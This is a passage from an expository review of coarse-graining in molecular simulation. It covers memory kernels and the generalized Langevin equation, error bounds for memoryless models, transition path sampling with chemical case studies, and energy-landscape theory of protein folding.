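In the 1960s, Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori showed that variables can be eliminated in this way from far more complicated systems. Let s be the chosen variable and L the generator, which gives average rates of change. Write e^(tL)f for the expected value of f after a time t. The projection P replaces any function by its equilibrium average over all configurations with the same s, and Q = 1 − P keeps the remainder. Then

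d/dt e^(tL)s = e^(tL)PLs + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−u)L) PL e^(uQL) QLs du + e^(tQL)QLs

The proof is short. Split the rate of change Ls into PLs and QLs, and apply e^(tL) to both. Then use

e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−u)L) PL e^(uQL) du

to expand the part that contains QLs. This formula follows from differentiating e^((t−u)L)e^(uQL) with respect to u and integrating from 0 to t.

The term with PLs is the present-state drift, the average velocity of s at its present value. The integral is the memory. The remaining term, the orthogonal dynamics, describes the part of the motion that averages to zero over configurations with the same initial s. Eliminating y produced the same three kinds of term.

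The identity is exact for any choice of s, but it saves no work by itself, because calculating the orthogonal dynamics is as hard as simulating the whole system. Researchers introduce approximations when they drop the memory, assume a form for it, or replace the orthogonal dynamics with random noise. Many studies assume that memory decays as a single exponential, but Weare and Dinner note that studies with more flexible assumptions have found no simple universal form.

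The version most used for molecules is the generalized Langevin equation:

m·s″ = −dF/ds − ∫₀ᵗ Γ(t−u)·s′(u) du + F_R(t)

Here m is an effective mass, F_R is the random force, and Γ is the memory kernel, which sets how strongly past velocities affect the present friction. The random force and the friction both come from the omitted atoms, so at equilibrium the average of F_R(0)·F_R(t) equals kT·Γ(t). If Γ fades almost instantly, the equation reduces to ordinary Langevin dynamics. Klimek, Dalton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins* that this relation between the random force and Γ is exact when F is a parabola but only approximate for other shapes. The usual equation is therefore an approximation for a molecule whose F has two valleys, even with memory included.

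### Measuring a memory kernel

A researcher can extract Γ from a recording of s alone. In *Accurate Memory Kernel Extraction from Discretized Time-Series Data*, Tepper, Dalton and Netz (2024) multiply the generalized Langevin equation by the initial velocity and average over the trajectory. The random force drops out because it is uncorrelated with that velocity. The resulting equation links Γ to measurable correlations, and a computer can solve it step by step in time. They then fit Γ with a sum of exponentials. Each exponential is equivalent to one hidden variable attached to s by a spring, so the elimination of y can be reversed by replacing the memory with hidden variables. The fitted equation therefore takes little compute to simulate.

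They tested this on a 10-microsecond simulation of Ala9, a chain of nine alanines that coils into a helix in water. They fitted the kernel with five exponentials, whose memory times ranged from 7 femtoseconds to 5.7 nanoseconds. On a flat landscape, the coordinate would take 6.8 nanoseconds to diffuse from the folded state to the barrier, so the slowest memory lasts about as long as the motion it affects.

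Memory can shorten or lengthen waiting times. Tepper and colleagues give a rule of thumb for a single exponential memory in a landscape with two valleys. Memory much shorter than a hundredth of the diffusion time has no noticeable effect. Memory between about a hundredth of the diffusion time and ten times the diffusion time speeds up barrier crossing compared with a memoryless equation that has the same total friction, and longer memory slows it. Ala9 falls in the range where memory speeds up folding.

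The extraction also needs closely spaced data. For Ala9, it failed once the time between recorded frames exceeded the average memory time, about a nanosecond. Fitting simulated correlations to the recorded ones worked with frames spaced up to the folding time apart, about 58 nanoseconds.

### Error bounds for a memoryless equation

Physicists have long argued that memory is negligible if the omitted variables relax quickly. Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, turned this into a bound on the error. They start from overdamped dynamics for all the atoms and replace the drift and noise strength of s by their equilibrium averages over configurations with the present value of s. The resulting equation has no memory and keeps the correct equilibrium distribution. If s changes at unit rate along its own gradient, as a Cartesian coordinate does, the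 error satisfies

E(t) ≤ (κ / 2ρkT)² · [H(0) − H(t)]

E(t) is the relative entropy between the true and predicted distributions of s at time t, which is zero when they match. H(t) measures how far the whole system's distribution is from equilibrium. The constant ρ is large when the other coordinates quickly move through all their arrangements at fixed s, and tiny when a hidden barrier prevents this. The constant κ measures how strongly the force on s depends on those coordinates. Other choices of s add a term for how much the length of its gradient varies at fixed s.

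For the pair x and y above, κ is b and ρ is k, so the factor in front of the brackets is 1/(4k). This is 0.0025 for the fast y and 2.5 for the slow y, and the bound for the slow y is too loose to be useful.

Molecules have stiff bonds, which might seem to guarantee a large ρ and a small error. But a stiff bond can also exert a large force on s. Legoll and Lelièvre model this with an energy V₀ + q²/ε, where a small ε confines the system near the surface q = 0. Both ρ and κ then grow as 1/ε, so the bound does not improve as the bond gets stiffer. The exception is a coordinate that satisfies

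∇s · ∇q = 0

This orthogonality condition means that moving in the stiff direction does not change s. Then κ stays moderate and the bound shrinks as ε², provided that the gradient of s has constant length at fixed s.

They tested the condition on a particle in a narrow, curved valley with two wells, at x = −1 and x = 1. The obvious coordinate, x, violates the condition, and its memoryless equation gave an average residence time of 24.4, against 31.6 in the full simulation. The coordinate x·e^(−2y) satisfies the condition and gave 32.7, against 32.5. Using only the free energy along that coordinate, with a constant noise strength, gave 6.4, about five times too short. These residence times are useful extra evidence, because the bound covers only the distribution of s at each moment. *Quantification of coarse-graining error in Langevin and overdamped Langevin dynamics*, a 2017 paper, extends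 the error analysis to dynamics with inertia.

In *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates*, Sule, Mehta and Cameron (2025) applied the orthogonality condition to butane. This chain of four carbons switches between a straight "anti" shape and two bent "gauche" shapes. They trained neural networks to find the surface the molecule stays near, and then to find a coordinate that varies only along that surface. The table gives the rate of anti-to-gauche transitions from each memoryless equation.

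| Coordinate | Transitions per 100 picoseconds |
|---|---|
| Full simulation | 1.13 ± 0.08 |
| Dihedral angle θ | 1.41 |
| Learned coordinate | 1.25 |
| sin θ and cos θ together | 1.19 |
| cos θ alone | 1.52 |

The learned coordinate's error is about 11% by these figures, although the abstract gives it as less than 10%. All the errors are overestimates, as the variational principle for the committor requires. The coordinate cos θ does worst, partly because it has the same value for both gauche shapes.

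This supports the condition only modestly. The learned coordinate is almost a relabelling of θ, and the pair sin θ and cos θ contains exactly the same information as θ. Relabelling does not change the rate when the free energy and diffusion coefficient are both exact, so the gap between 1.41 and 1.19 probably reflects numerical error, and it is larger than the improvement from learning. The result for the hydrogens, which researchers often discard before analysis, is clearer. When Sule and colleagues used only distances and angles among the carbons, the learned surface followed cos θ and merged the two gauche shapes, but including the hydrogens separated them.

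### Does protein folding have memory?

The mean squared displacement of many protein coordinates grows as t^α with α below 1, more slowly than in ordinary diffusion (α = 1). Researchers disagree about whether this subdiffusion is a basic feature of folding or a sign that they chose the wrong coordinate.

Klimek and colleagues, in Roland Netz's group, analyzed all-atom simulations of λ-repressor, protein G and the designed three-helix protein α3D, using the fraction of native contacts as the coordinate. They also analyzed Ala9, using the lengths of its hydrogen bonds. Three exponentials described each protein's memory kernel, and five described Ala9's. On average, each memory time is 9 to 21 times longer than the one before, and each friction coefficient is 2.7 to 5.3 times larger.

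Such a hierarchy imitates a power law over a limited range of times. If c is the ratio of successive memory times and d the ratio of friction coefficients, the predicted exponent is

α = ln(c/d) / ln c

For α3D, the formula gives about 0.45 with c = 21 and d = 5.3, compared with 0.41 in the simulation. The formula does not use the free-energy surface, so its success suggests that memory, rather than the barriers, causes the subdiffusion. A separate theoretical paper by Klimek, Dalton and Netz (2025), *Subdiffusion from competition between multi-exponential friction memory and energy barriers*, supports this for barriers up to about 2 kT. Higher barriers also affect the motion at long times. The four molecules have barriers from 1.3 to 5 kT, which extends above this limit.

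The generalized Langevin equation reproduced the displacements and folding times in the protein simulations. Memoryless equations with the same free energy failed at intermediate times, even when the friction could vary with the coordinate. But they worked at the longest times, because the memory fades well before the protein has diffused to the barrier. This fits Zheng and Best's finding that simple diffusion along native contacts gives good folding rates. Memory is therefore needed to describe how these proteins move on the way to folding, but it matters much less for predicting the overall folding time.

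Krivov (2010), in *Is Protein Folding Sub-Diffusive?*, used the same kind of simplified λ-repressor model as Allen and colleagues but reached a different conclusion. The trajectory contained about 100 folding and unfolding events. With the number of native contacts as the coordinate, motion at the transition state was subdiffusive, and the standard rate formula for diffusion predicted 1,200 events. Krivov then adjusted which pairs of atoms counted as contacts, and at what distances, to raise the barrier as far as possible. Motion at the transition state became diffusive, and the predicted number of events fell to 168. Using a weighted sum of distances between atoms as the coordinate instead gave nearly the same barrier and a prediction of 154 events.

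Krivov argues that the valleys overlap along a poor coordinate, which lowers the apparent barrier. Diffusive motion would cross this lower barrier too often. The real number of crossings is the same for every coordinate that separates the states, so motion along the poor coordinate must be slower than diffusion.

This result is convincing for the transition state of that model. However, the optimized coordinate still gave subdiffusion inside the native valley, and optimizing it for another barrier made the motion at the first barrier subdiffusive again. Some of the exponents Krivov found were also too high because the coordinate had overfitted the trajectory. The model also leaves out explicit water and competing attractions, which could add slow variables in a real protein.

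The two sets of results are compatible. By the Mori–Zwanzig identity, memory depends on the coordinate as well as the protein, so native contacts can have a long memory while a better coordinate has little. Researchers still dispute whether such a coordinate exists for a realistic protein. Klimek and colleagues report that several established coordinates for λ-repressor have different memory kernels but similar power-law decay. This is evidence that the decay isn't peculiar to one coordinate, but none of these coordinates came from an optimization like Krivov's. Klimek and colleagues also argue that experiments can measure only certain coordinates, so a memoryless one may be out of reach in practice. A memory kernel is useful for interpreting such experiments whether or not a coordinate with little memory exists.

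A direct test would apply both methods to the same all-atom trajectories. It would optimize a coordinate on half of the data and extract the memory kernel from the other half, to avoid rewarding overfitting. If the long memory times disappeared, Krivov's view would gain strong support. If they survived for every coordinate, including a good estimate of the committor, Netz's group would have the better case. Some memory could remain even with the committor, because a one-variable equation for it gives exact average travel times but not their full spread. The test should therefore measure how much memory remains and check whether it affects predictions.

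Another test is to take configurations with the same coordinate value, group them by their pasts, launch new trajectories from each group and compare how they move. If the groups move differently, the coordinate omits something relevant. Changing the protein is a less decisive test. Klimek and colleagues cite a study in which lowering the pH, which removes salt bridges between parts of the protein, greatly weakened the slowest friction components. This suggests that the memory has a physical cause, but Krivov could reply that a better coordinate would include the salt bridges.

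### Correcting a Markov model for memory

A researcher who cannot find a memoryless coordinate can still correct for the memory. One correction starts from a Markov state model, which is a kinetic network with a fixed lag time. Suppose a molecule has two equally populated states and is in its starting state with probability 0.90 after one lag. Without memory, this probability would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after two lags. If the probability in the data is 0.86, the motion between the states has memory.

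The usual remedy is to lengthen the lag time until the relaxation times stop changing, as in Naguszewski and Quigley's rate models. In this example, the relaxation time is 4.5 lags when calculated from one lag and 6.1 when calculated from two, so it is still changing. But a longer lag leaves fewer independent pieces of trajectory to count.

A memory-corrected model keeps the short lag and adds the discrepancy as a separate term. Let T(n) be the matrix of transition probabilities after n lags. Then

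K = T(2) − T(1)²

T(n+1) ≈ T(1)·T(n) + K·T(n−1)

For three lags, the corrected model predicts a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the memoryless model. The same method gives further terms from T(3), T(4) and so on, without assuming anything about the kernel's shape.

Weare and Dinner describe tests of this approach on a toy landscape with three wells and on a nine-residue peptide that switches between left- and right-handed helices. Including memory cut the lag time needed for accurate average transition times and equilibrium populations about tenfold. For two insulin molecules separating from each other, one correction term was enough. The remaining memory is short because these models use many cells or functions of many variables, which already capture most of the slow motion, whereas a model with a single poor coordinate needs much more correction.

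### Delay embedding

Delay embedding adds recent values of the variables to the description, so that the "present state" includes a stretch of the past. The first example shows why this can work. Two values of x a short time apart give its velocity, and without noise the equation for x then gives the hidden variable:

y = (dx/dt + a·x) / b

Takens' theorem generalizes this by showing that a long enough series of observations can usually reconstruct the full state of a deterministic system. Thermal noise makes reconstruction harder because random kicks obscure the velocity over short intervals. But once the series covers the memory time, the extended description should be approximately Markovian.

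Adding n past values of each of m variables enlarges the description from m numbers to m(n + 1). Covering the 5.7-nanosecond memory of Ala9 with a frame every 0.2 nanoseconds would take about 29 past values, so one coordinate would become 30 numbers. Nevertheless, Weare and Dinner report that delay embedding allowed researchers to describe the folding of two small proteins, Fip35 and Trp-cage, with a few physically meaningful variables and their histories. They call for a comparison of delay embedding and memory-corrected models on larger systems, to see how much data each needs and how sensitive each is to its settings.

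## Sampling pathways without choosing a coordinate

Free-energy surfaces, biases and memory kernels all require choosing a variable first. In transition path sampling, which David Chandler and coworkers developed in the late 1990s, researchers collect complete transition paths from unbiased dynamics and look for a good coordinate afterward. This is computationally feasible because the crossing itself is brief and path sampling skips the long wait before it.

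### A random walk among trajectories

An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation is a random walk among configurations. The program proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes each configuration appear as often as its Boltzmann probability requires. Transition path sampling does the same with whole trajectories. Let x₀, x₁, … x_L be the successive snapshots of a trajectory, each with all the positions and velocities. The walk should visit this trajectory with a probability proportional to

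h_A(x₀) · ρ(x₀) · p(x₀→x₁) · p(x₁→x₂) · … · p(x_{L−1}→x_L) · h_B(x_L)

Here ρ is the equilibrium probability of the first snapshot, and each p is the probability that the dynamics lead from one snapshot to the next. The function h_A is 1 if a snapshot is in the reactant state A and 0 otherwise, and h_B is defined the same way for the product state B. Without h_A and h_B, the formula gives the probability of seeing the trajectory in an ordinary simulation.

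Bolhuis and Lechner (2011), in *On the Relation Between Projections of the Reweighted Path Ensemble*, stress that this constraint acts on whole trajectories, not on the configurations along them. Metadynamics changes how the molecule moves, whereas path sampling only discards trajectories that fail to connect A with B. The trajectories it keeps are a fair sample of the transitions that would occur in an extremely long ordinary simulation.

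### One shooting move

The walk needs a way to turn one transition path into another. Dellago, Bolhuis and Chandler (1999), in *On the calculation of reaction rate constants in the transition path ensemble*, describe the standard one, the shooting move:

1. Pick a moment at random on the current path.
2. Keep the positions at that moment and change the velocities slightly, at random.
3. Run the dynamics backward and forward from there, to the same total length as before.
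4. Reject the new trajectory if it does not start in A and reach B. If it does, accept it with probability min[1, ρ(new x₀)/ρ(old x₀)].

After a rejection, the old path counts once more in the averages. The ratio in step 4 gives each path its proper weight. If the dynamics conserve energy, the ratio depends only on how much energy the velocity change added, so a change that adds 1 kT passes this step 37% of the time. The completely new velocities in aimless shooting already have the right weights, so for paths of fixed length, the new path only has to connect A with B. If the length varies, the ratio is also multiplied by the old length over the new one, because any given moment is less likely to be picked on a longer path.

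Starting from the middle matters because molecular motion is chaotic. A small change at the beginning of the path would grow until the trajectory missed B. A change near the barrier has less time to grow, and both states attract trajectories that come close to them. Very small changes produce nearly the same path, while large ones mostly produce paths that fail to connect the two states. For a two-atom molecule in a simple fluid, Dellago and colleagues found that the walk was most efficient when about 40% of moves were accepted.

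Long paths over rough landscapes are harder to sample. In *Practical and conceptual path sampling issues*, Bolhuis and Dellago (2015) estimate that a two-way shot from a point with committor q succeeds with probability of roughly q(1 − q), which is less than 5% at q = 0.05. A one-way shot replaces only the part of the path on one side of the shooting point, and a backward shot from the same point succeeds 95% of the time. Because each one-way shot leaves the other part unchanged, backward and forward shots have to alternate before the whole path is new. In one of their examples, the middle of the path never changed even though the program kept accepting moves.

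In this procedure, the researcher chooses variables only to define h_A and h_B. Defining the two states is much easier than guessing the route between them, and can usually be done from ordinary simulations started in each state. The procedure does not use the location of the barrier or the order of events. It needs an initial path, but that path can be artificial because the walk gradually replaces it.

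### Water's part in separating an ion pair

In 1999, Geissler, Dellago and Chandler used path sampling to study how a model pair of table salt ions separates in water, an early application of the method. The distance between the ions fails the histogram test for this process. Transition state theory with that distance as the coordinate predicted that the ions would stay in contact for about 3 picoseconds, but they stayed for about 20. The transition states had a broad range of distances, and collective motions of the water played an important part in the paths.

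Geissler and colleagues attributed the delay to free-energy barriers in the arrangement of the water, which the distance between the ions leaves out. A sevenfold increase in the lifetime corresponds to about 2 kT of additional barrier height. The usual explanation would have been friction, in which the surrounding water jostles the ions and many crossings fail. Krivov's argument about protein folding is similar, because a barrier in an omitted variable can look like slow motion along the chosen one.

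The paths did not show which property of the water matters. *Solvent Dynamics In Ion Pair Dissociation* combines the distance with a local density of water molecules, and *Committors without Descriptors* uses the number of water molecules bridging the two ions. *NaCl Dissociation Explored Through Predictive Power Path Sampling Analysis* still describes the mechanism as not fully understood.

### How a water molecule splits

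A water molecule occasionally splits into a hydroxide ion and a proton, which joins a neighboring molecule to form hydronium. This process sets the pH of pure water. A given molecule splits about once every 10 hours on average, or once every 3.6 × 10¹⁹ femtoseconds. Christoph Dellago said in a University of Rochester press release that a direct simulation would have taken many times the age of the universe.

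Earlier quantum-mechanical simulations had separated the ions along a coordinate chosen in advance, such as a distance, so the stretching of one bond seemed to be the event to explain. In 2001, Geissler and colleagues combined path sampling with forces calculated from quantum mechanics and found that the decisive events involve the surrounding molecules. *The statistics of electric field fluctuations in liquid water* (Reischl, Köfinger and Dellago, 2009) recounts the mechanism. On rare occasions, the surrounding water produces an electric field strong enough to pull a proton off a water molecule. The charges then move apart along a chain of hydrogen bonds as protons hop from molecule to molecule. The ions can quickly recombine while the chain is intact, and they separate for good only if the chain breaks first. Two configurations with the same distance between the ions can therefore lead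 to different outcomes, depending on whether the chain is intact.

The 2001 study did not find the origin of the field, and no local pattern of hydrogen bonds seemed to explain it. Reischl and colleagues looked for the origin in a simulation of 1,000 rigid water molecules. These molecules could not split, but they did produce fields, and even the strongest fields came from charges less than 7 ångströms away. *Local initiation conditions for water autoionization* (Moqadam, Lervik and colleagues, 2018) then analyzed thousands of trajectories in which bonds could break, and identified a few local variables that act as triggers. If a bond stretches while all of them are near their ideal values, the chance of the first step of dissociation rises from 10⁻⁷ to 0.4. This explanation came 17 years after the first paths, partly because someone had to think of the right variables to test.

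Path sampling also inherits any errors in the forces and the equations of motion. *Nuclear quantum effects and the Grotthuss mechanism dictate the pH of liquid* (2025), which used a neural network trained on quantum-mechanical energies, attributes water's pH partly to the quantum behavior of the nuclei. Sampling more classical trajectories cannot reveal such an effect.

### Two routes to methane hydrate

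Methane hydrate is an icelike solid in which cages of water molecules hold methane. It lies under the ocean floor in huge amounts and clogs gas pipelines. Researchers had proposed several mechanisms for how it first forms. According to the "blob" hypothesis, methane and water gather into a disordered cluster, which hardens into an amorphous solid and later crystallizes. Many simulations supported an amorphous first step, but most used strong cooling or extra methane to make the solid form quickly.

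Arjun, Berendsen and Bolhuis (2019), in *Unbiased atomistic insight in the competing nucleation mechanisms of methane hydrates*, sampled paths under milder conditions, 18 to 33 kelvin below the melting point of their model. To make a first path, they melted a crystal at 400 kelvin and reversed the trajectory. They then launched new trajectories from this path at the temperature of interest until one reached the liquid and another the solid, and joined the two. The sampling totaled more than a millisecond across four temperatures, enough for roughly 2,000 nucleation trajectories of about half a microsecond each.

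They told the products apart by comparing the numbers of two kinds of cage. The smaller has 12 pentagonal faces, and the larger has two hexagonal faces as well. A perfect crystal of the stable form has three large cages for every small one, while the amorphous solid has at least as many small cages as large ones. At 270 kelvin, 80% of the paths ended in the amorphous solid. At 285 kelvin, the large cages dominated throughout, and the clusters grew directly into the stable crystal. At 280 kelvin, the walk switched back and forth between the two routes.

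Under Ostwald's step rule, a common rule of thumb, a less stable form appears before the most stable one. The paths at 285 kelvin seem to break this rule, though Arjun and colleagues note that every path begins with a small disordered cluster, which could count as the first step. Direct crystallization had already occurred in an earlier simulation at constant energy. The new result was that the route depends on temperature and that the two routes diverge early. At 280 kelvin, clusters of up to 50 methane molecules looked the same on both routes, but by 80 to 100 molecules, around the critical size, their cages differed.

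The best reaction coordinate changed with temperature too. Arjun and colleagues used Peters and Trout's likelihood method and found that cluster size was enough at low temperature, but that the number of large cages also mattered at high temperature. A coordinate tested only on the amorphous route would have left out the variable that controls crystallization.

### The roaming atom in formaldehyde

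Chemists discovered roaming, a reaction route nobody had thought to look for, without using path sampling. They had expected energetic formaldehyde (H₂CO) to break into H₂ and carbon monoxide by passing over a known saddle point, the lowest pass on the energy surface. On that route, the departing H₂ pushes against the carbon atom, which sets the CO spinning fast and leaves the H₂ with little vibration. In 1993, C. Bradley Moore's group at Berkeley saw an unexplained excess of slowly spinning CO once the formaldehyde had enough energy to lose a single hydrogen atom.

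Townsend, Lahankar and colleagues (2004), in *The roaming atom*, measured the speeds of CO fragments in selected rotational states. Conservation of momentum then gives the speed of the H₂, and conservation of energy gives the energy left inside it. Some of the slowly rotating CO came with H₂ that vibrated strongly. Bowman and Suits (2011), in *Roaming reactions*, explain that this ruled out the known route because no passage over its saddle point could stretch or compress the H₂ so much.

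Townsend and colleagues compared the measurements with trajectories on an energy surface that extended far beyond the saddle point. Bowman and Suits, who took part in the study, describe hundreds of thousands of these trajectories, each starting from formaldehyde's normal shape and running until the molecule broke up. In some of them, one hydrogen atom almost escaped, moved around the rest of the molecule at a distance of 3 to 4 ångströms, and then pulled off the other hydrogen. These trajectories bypassed the saddle point entirely and reproduced the measured speeds.

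Transition state theory could not reveal this route because it uses the energy surface only near the path of lowest energy, and the atom roams outside that region. Chemists have since found roaming in many other molecules. *Wherever I May Roam* reports that later work identified roaming as the main route to the molecular products when acetaldehyde is excited by 308-nanometer light.

*A Three-Degree-of-Freedom Chesnavich Model for Roaming* (2026) reports that a model with only two degrees of freedom, in which a hydrogen atom moves in a plane around a rigid HCO fragment, reproduces the roaming mechanism in formaldehyde. Two variables are therefore enough to describe roaming, but nobody could have known which two to choose before seeing the route.

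### Walks that stay in one channel

Bolhuis and Dellago call the freedom from a reaction coordinate the biggest selling point of path sampling. The method does have this freedom, but it still relies on a prior assumption, because the first path is a guess about the mechanism and the random walk through path space may never move away from that guess.

Each new path resembles the old one, at least at first. If two routes lie on opposite sides of a high ridge, the paths in between fail to connect A with B, and the program rejects them. A shot from a point before the routes divide can still switch routes. But if q is 0.001 at that point, a forward shot succeeds only about once in a thousand tries, and some successes take the old route again. A run of ordinary length may therefore return hundreds of varied paths that all follow the same route.

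How often this happens depends on the system. In *Chemical dynamics of the protonated water trimer analyzed by transition path sampling*, Geissler and colleagues also studied a proton moving among three water molecules. The walk visited two classes of paths in the correct proportions, despite a high energy barrier between their transition states. The hydrate walk also switched at 280 kelvin, probably because its two routes do not separate until the cluster is more than half its critical size. Neither result guarantees that a walk will switch in a protein, where the routes may separate much earlier.

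The main remedy is replica exchange between path ensembles. The researcher draws a series of surfaces, called interfaces, between A and B, and runs one walk for each. The first walk collects paths that leave A and cross the first interface, even if they then fall back to A. The second requires paths to cross the second interface, and so on up to B. Two neighboring walks can swap paths whenever each path meets the other walk's condition. Over many swaps, a path on one route can therefore shrink to a short excursion from A and then advance again along a different route. One kind of swap also brings in new excursions from an ordinary simulation inside A.

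The same calculation gives the reaction rate. If one in ten of the paths that cross each interface also crosses the next, ten stages are enough to measure an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying this probability by how often the system leaves A gives the rate, with failed crossings already accounted for. The interfaces require an order parameter, but Bolhuis and Dellago explain that a poor one slows the calculation without changing the rate it gives.

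The slowdown can still make the sampling impractical. With several states, there can be hundreds of interfaces, and the walks are hard to run in parallel because their paths take different times to compute. The remedy also depends on A being a single well-mixed state. If A has two halves separated by a hidden barrier, and each half leads to a different route, the ordinary simulation inside A may stay in one half and supply excursions toward only one route. Exchanging paths with walks at higher temperature can help, but it takes more computation. A check that takes less computation is to start several walks from initial paths made in different ways and see whether their results eventually agree.

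### Wrong end states and unsuspected products

Loose definitions of A and B cause a different failure. In an example from Bolhuis and Dellago, an order parameter fluctuates between 0 and 0.4 in state A and between 0.6 and 1 in state B. Defining the states by those full ranges is too loose, because a trajectory from A may touch 0.6 and fall straight back without having made the transition. The program still accepts it as a transition path, and later shots from it rarely leave A's side of the barrier, so the walk gets stuck among paths that never make the transition.

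They recommend much stricter definitions, such as 0 to 0.05 for A and 0.95 to 1 for B. A system that has entered a state will soon visit its extreme values. As a guide, they suggest that no more than one in 10¹⁰ configurations at the edge of A's definition should belong to B. Stricter definitions work only if the order parameter separates the states. If an unknown state C has the same order parameter values as B, the program will accept paths to C as successes.

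The definition of the product state can also exclude some pathways. Arjun and colleagues defined theirs by the size of the solid cluster without specifying its structure, so one walk could sample paths to both the amorphous solid and the crystal. If they had required a crystal, the walk would have rejected every path to the amorphous solid, and they would have missed the competition between the two routes.

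Even when A and B are defined correctly, a path can fall into a long-lived intermediate state and stay there far longer than the transition takes, which wastes computing time. Treating each intermediate as a separate state solves this, but sampling each pair of states separately would mean 45 pairs for ten states. Multiple-state path sampling instead accepts a path between any two of the defined states, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of states rather than its square. Bolhuis and Dellago consider about ten states practical.

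The researcher has to list all of these states. A trajectory that enters an unlisted state reaches neither A nor B in the time allowed, and if the program only records a failed shot, the researcher won't learn about the new state. Bolhuis and Dellago describe a version of the method that treats such a trapped path as a sign of an unlisted state. The researcher examines the state, adds it to the list and continues. This works well for products close to the sampled routes, but it doesn't help find a product that the molecule reaches by leaving A in some other direction, because no shot goes that way.

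The formaldehyde calculation avoided this problem because it specified no product. Its trajectories started from the reactant and ended wherever the molecule broke up. Roaming yields the same H₂ and CO as the conventional route, so path sampling with those end states would have accepted a roaming path, but a walk that began at the saddle point would still have had to find one. Launching trajectories from the reactant makes the search more open-ended, but it is practical only when reactions are frequent, as they are in a molecule with plenty of energy. For a water molecule that goes 10 hours before splitting, almost every trajectory would end before the split.

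## Why protein folding can be described simply

Zheng and Best could predict the folding rates of small proteins from a single variable, the fraction of native contacts (Q). A chain of amino acids in random order would probably not allow such a simple description. The usual explanation is that evolution has selected sequences whose energy falls fairly steadily as the chain approaches its folded structure.

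### Levinthal's counting problem

In the late 1960s, Cyrus Levinthal asked how a protein could find its folded structure among so many possible ones. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple version of the argument. If each of 100 residues (the amino acid units of the chain) can take only two conformations, the chain has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conformations. Trying one every picosecond would take about 10¹⁸ seconds, or more than ten billion years. Textbooks usually cite a 1968 paper by Levinthal for this calculation, but according to a letter in *The Scientist*, the paper does not contain it.

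The argument assumes that the chain is equally likely to try any conformation. Bryngelson and colleagues compare this to a flat golf course with a single hole. At the other extreme, if each residue could find its correct conformation independently and keep it, each would need two tries on average, and the whole chain would need about 200 tries, or 0.2 nanoseconds.

Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987), in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, noted that unfolded proteins take from a millisecond to 100 seconds or more to refold, which is far too fast for a random search and far too slow for a simple slide downhill. The energy landscape must therefore slope overall toward the folded structure but be rough enough to slow the chain on the way.

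### Frustration

The roughness comes from frustration, which means that no arrangement of a system can satisfy all its interactions at once. The standard example is a spin glass, a magnetic alloy in which some pairs of atomic magnets have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, with the two kinds of pair mixed at random. Whichever way a magnet points, it usually satisfies its interactions with some neighbors but not others. The alloy therefore has many very different arrangements with nearly the same low energy.

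A chain of amino acids has the same problem. Oily residues lower their energy by touching each other, away from water. But bringing two of them together also moves the residues next to them in the chain, and those may end up beside unsuitable partners. A stretch of chain may also favor a helix when the best overall packing requires a different shape.

Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed that natural proteins largely avoid such conflicts, and called this the principle of minimal frustration. In a natural protein's folded structure, the local shape of the chain is compatible with the contacts between distant residues. Their model gives native interactions, the ones present in the folded structure, a lower energy than the average nonnative interaction, and treats nonnative energies as random. A misfolded chain therefore still has conflicts, but they don't outweigh the general advantage of native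 contacts.

### The funnel as a correlation

Most accounts of protein folding illustrate it with a drawing of a funnel, with unfolded conformations around the rim and the folded structure at the bottom. The funnel shape means that the more similar a conformation is to the folded structure, the lower its energy tends to be.

Bryngelson and colleagues show the difference with two model chains on a cubic grid, each with 27 units of two kinds. A contact has energy −3 between units of the same kind and −1 between units of different kinds. The most compact shapes are cubes with 28 contacts. The first sequence can fold so that all 28 contacts are between units of the same kind, for a total energy of −84. Most conformations with slightly higher energy share 18 to 26 of these contacts. For example, one with energy −78 shares 26.

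The second sequence is frustrated. Its lowest-energy structure has four weak contacts and an energy of −76, and some conformations with nearly the same energy share only 4 to 12 contacts with it. One of them has an energy of −72 and shares nine contacts. A chain in that conformation is close to the minimum in energy but would have to unfold almost completely to reach it. Low energy is therefore a good sign that the chain is nearly folded for the first sequence, but not for the second.

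Chong and Ham (2018), in *Examining a Thermodynamic Order Parameter of Protein Folding*, measured this correlation in atomistic simulations. For each configuration of the protein, they added the energy of its atoms to the free energy of the surrounding water. The sum, f, includes the entropy of the water but not that of the chain, because it is calculated for a single configuration. In a 400-microsecond simulation of villin HP-35, the correlation between f and Q had a magnitude of 0.86.

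Chong and Ham (2019), in *Folding Free Energy Landscape of Ordered and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, then compared the slopes for different proteins. From Q = 0 to Q = 1, f fell by about 48 kilocalories per mole for HP-35 and 49 for a WW domain, a small protein made of strands. It fell by only 24 for pKID, a protein of similar length that stays disordered on its own. pKID folds when it binds its partner protein, and f then fell by 54, with an error of 13. The simulations used different force fields and temperatures, which could explain small differences but probably not a factor of two.

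The average f(Q) is different from the free-energy curve F(Q), which also includes the entropy of the chain:

F(Q) = f(Q) − T·S(Q)

As Q rises, both f and the number of conformations available to the chain fall. These two effects largely cancel, typically leaving a curve with two valleys and a barrier of a few kT between them, so a protein with a steep funnel can still have a folding barrier.

### The random energy model

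How strong must the bias toward the folded structure be? Bryngelson and Wolynes answered this with the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida had introduced for spin glasses. The model ignores the details of the chain and draws the energy of each misfolded conformation independently from a bell curve with mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE. If S₀ is the conformational entropy, the chain has e^(S₀/k) conformations, and the number near energy E is proportional to

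e^(S₀/k) · e^(−(E−Ē)²/2ΔE²)

Far enough below the mean, the expected number drops below one and the chain runs out of conformations. The lowest energy of a random sequence therefore lies at about

Ē − ΔE·√(2S₀/k)

At temperature T, the Boltzmann factor favors low energies. Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997), in *Theory of Protein Folding*, multiply it by the bell curve and find that the most probable energy is Ē − ΔE²/kT. The entropy of the conformations that the chain actually occupies is

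S(T) = S₀ − ΔE²/(2kT²)

This entropy shrinks as the chain cools and reaches zero at the glass temperature Tg:

kTg = ΔE / √(2S₀/k)

Below Tg, the chain freezes into one of a few low-energy conformations. Bryngelson and Wolynes point out that identical chains in a solution would freeze into different conformations.

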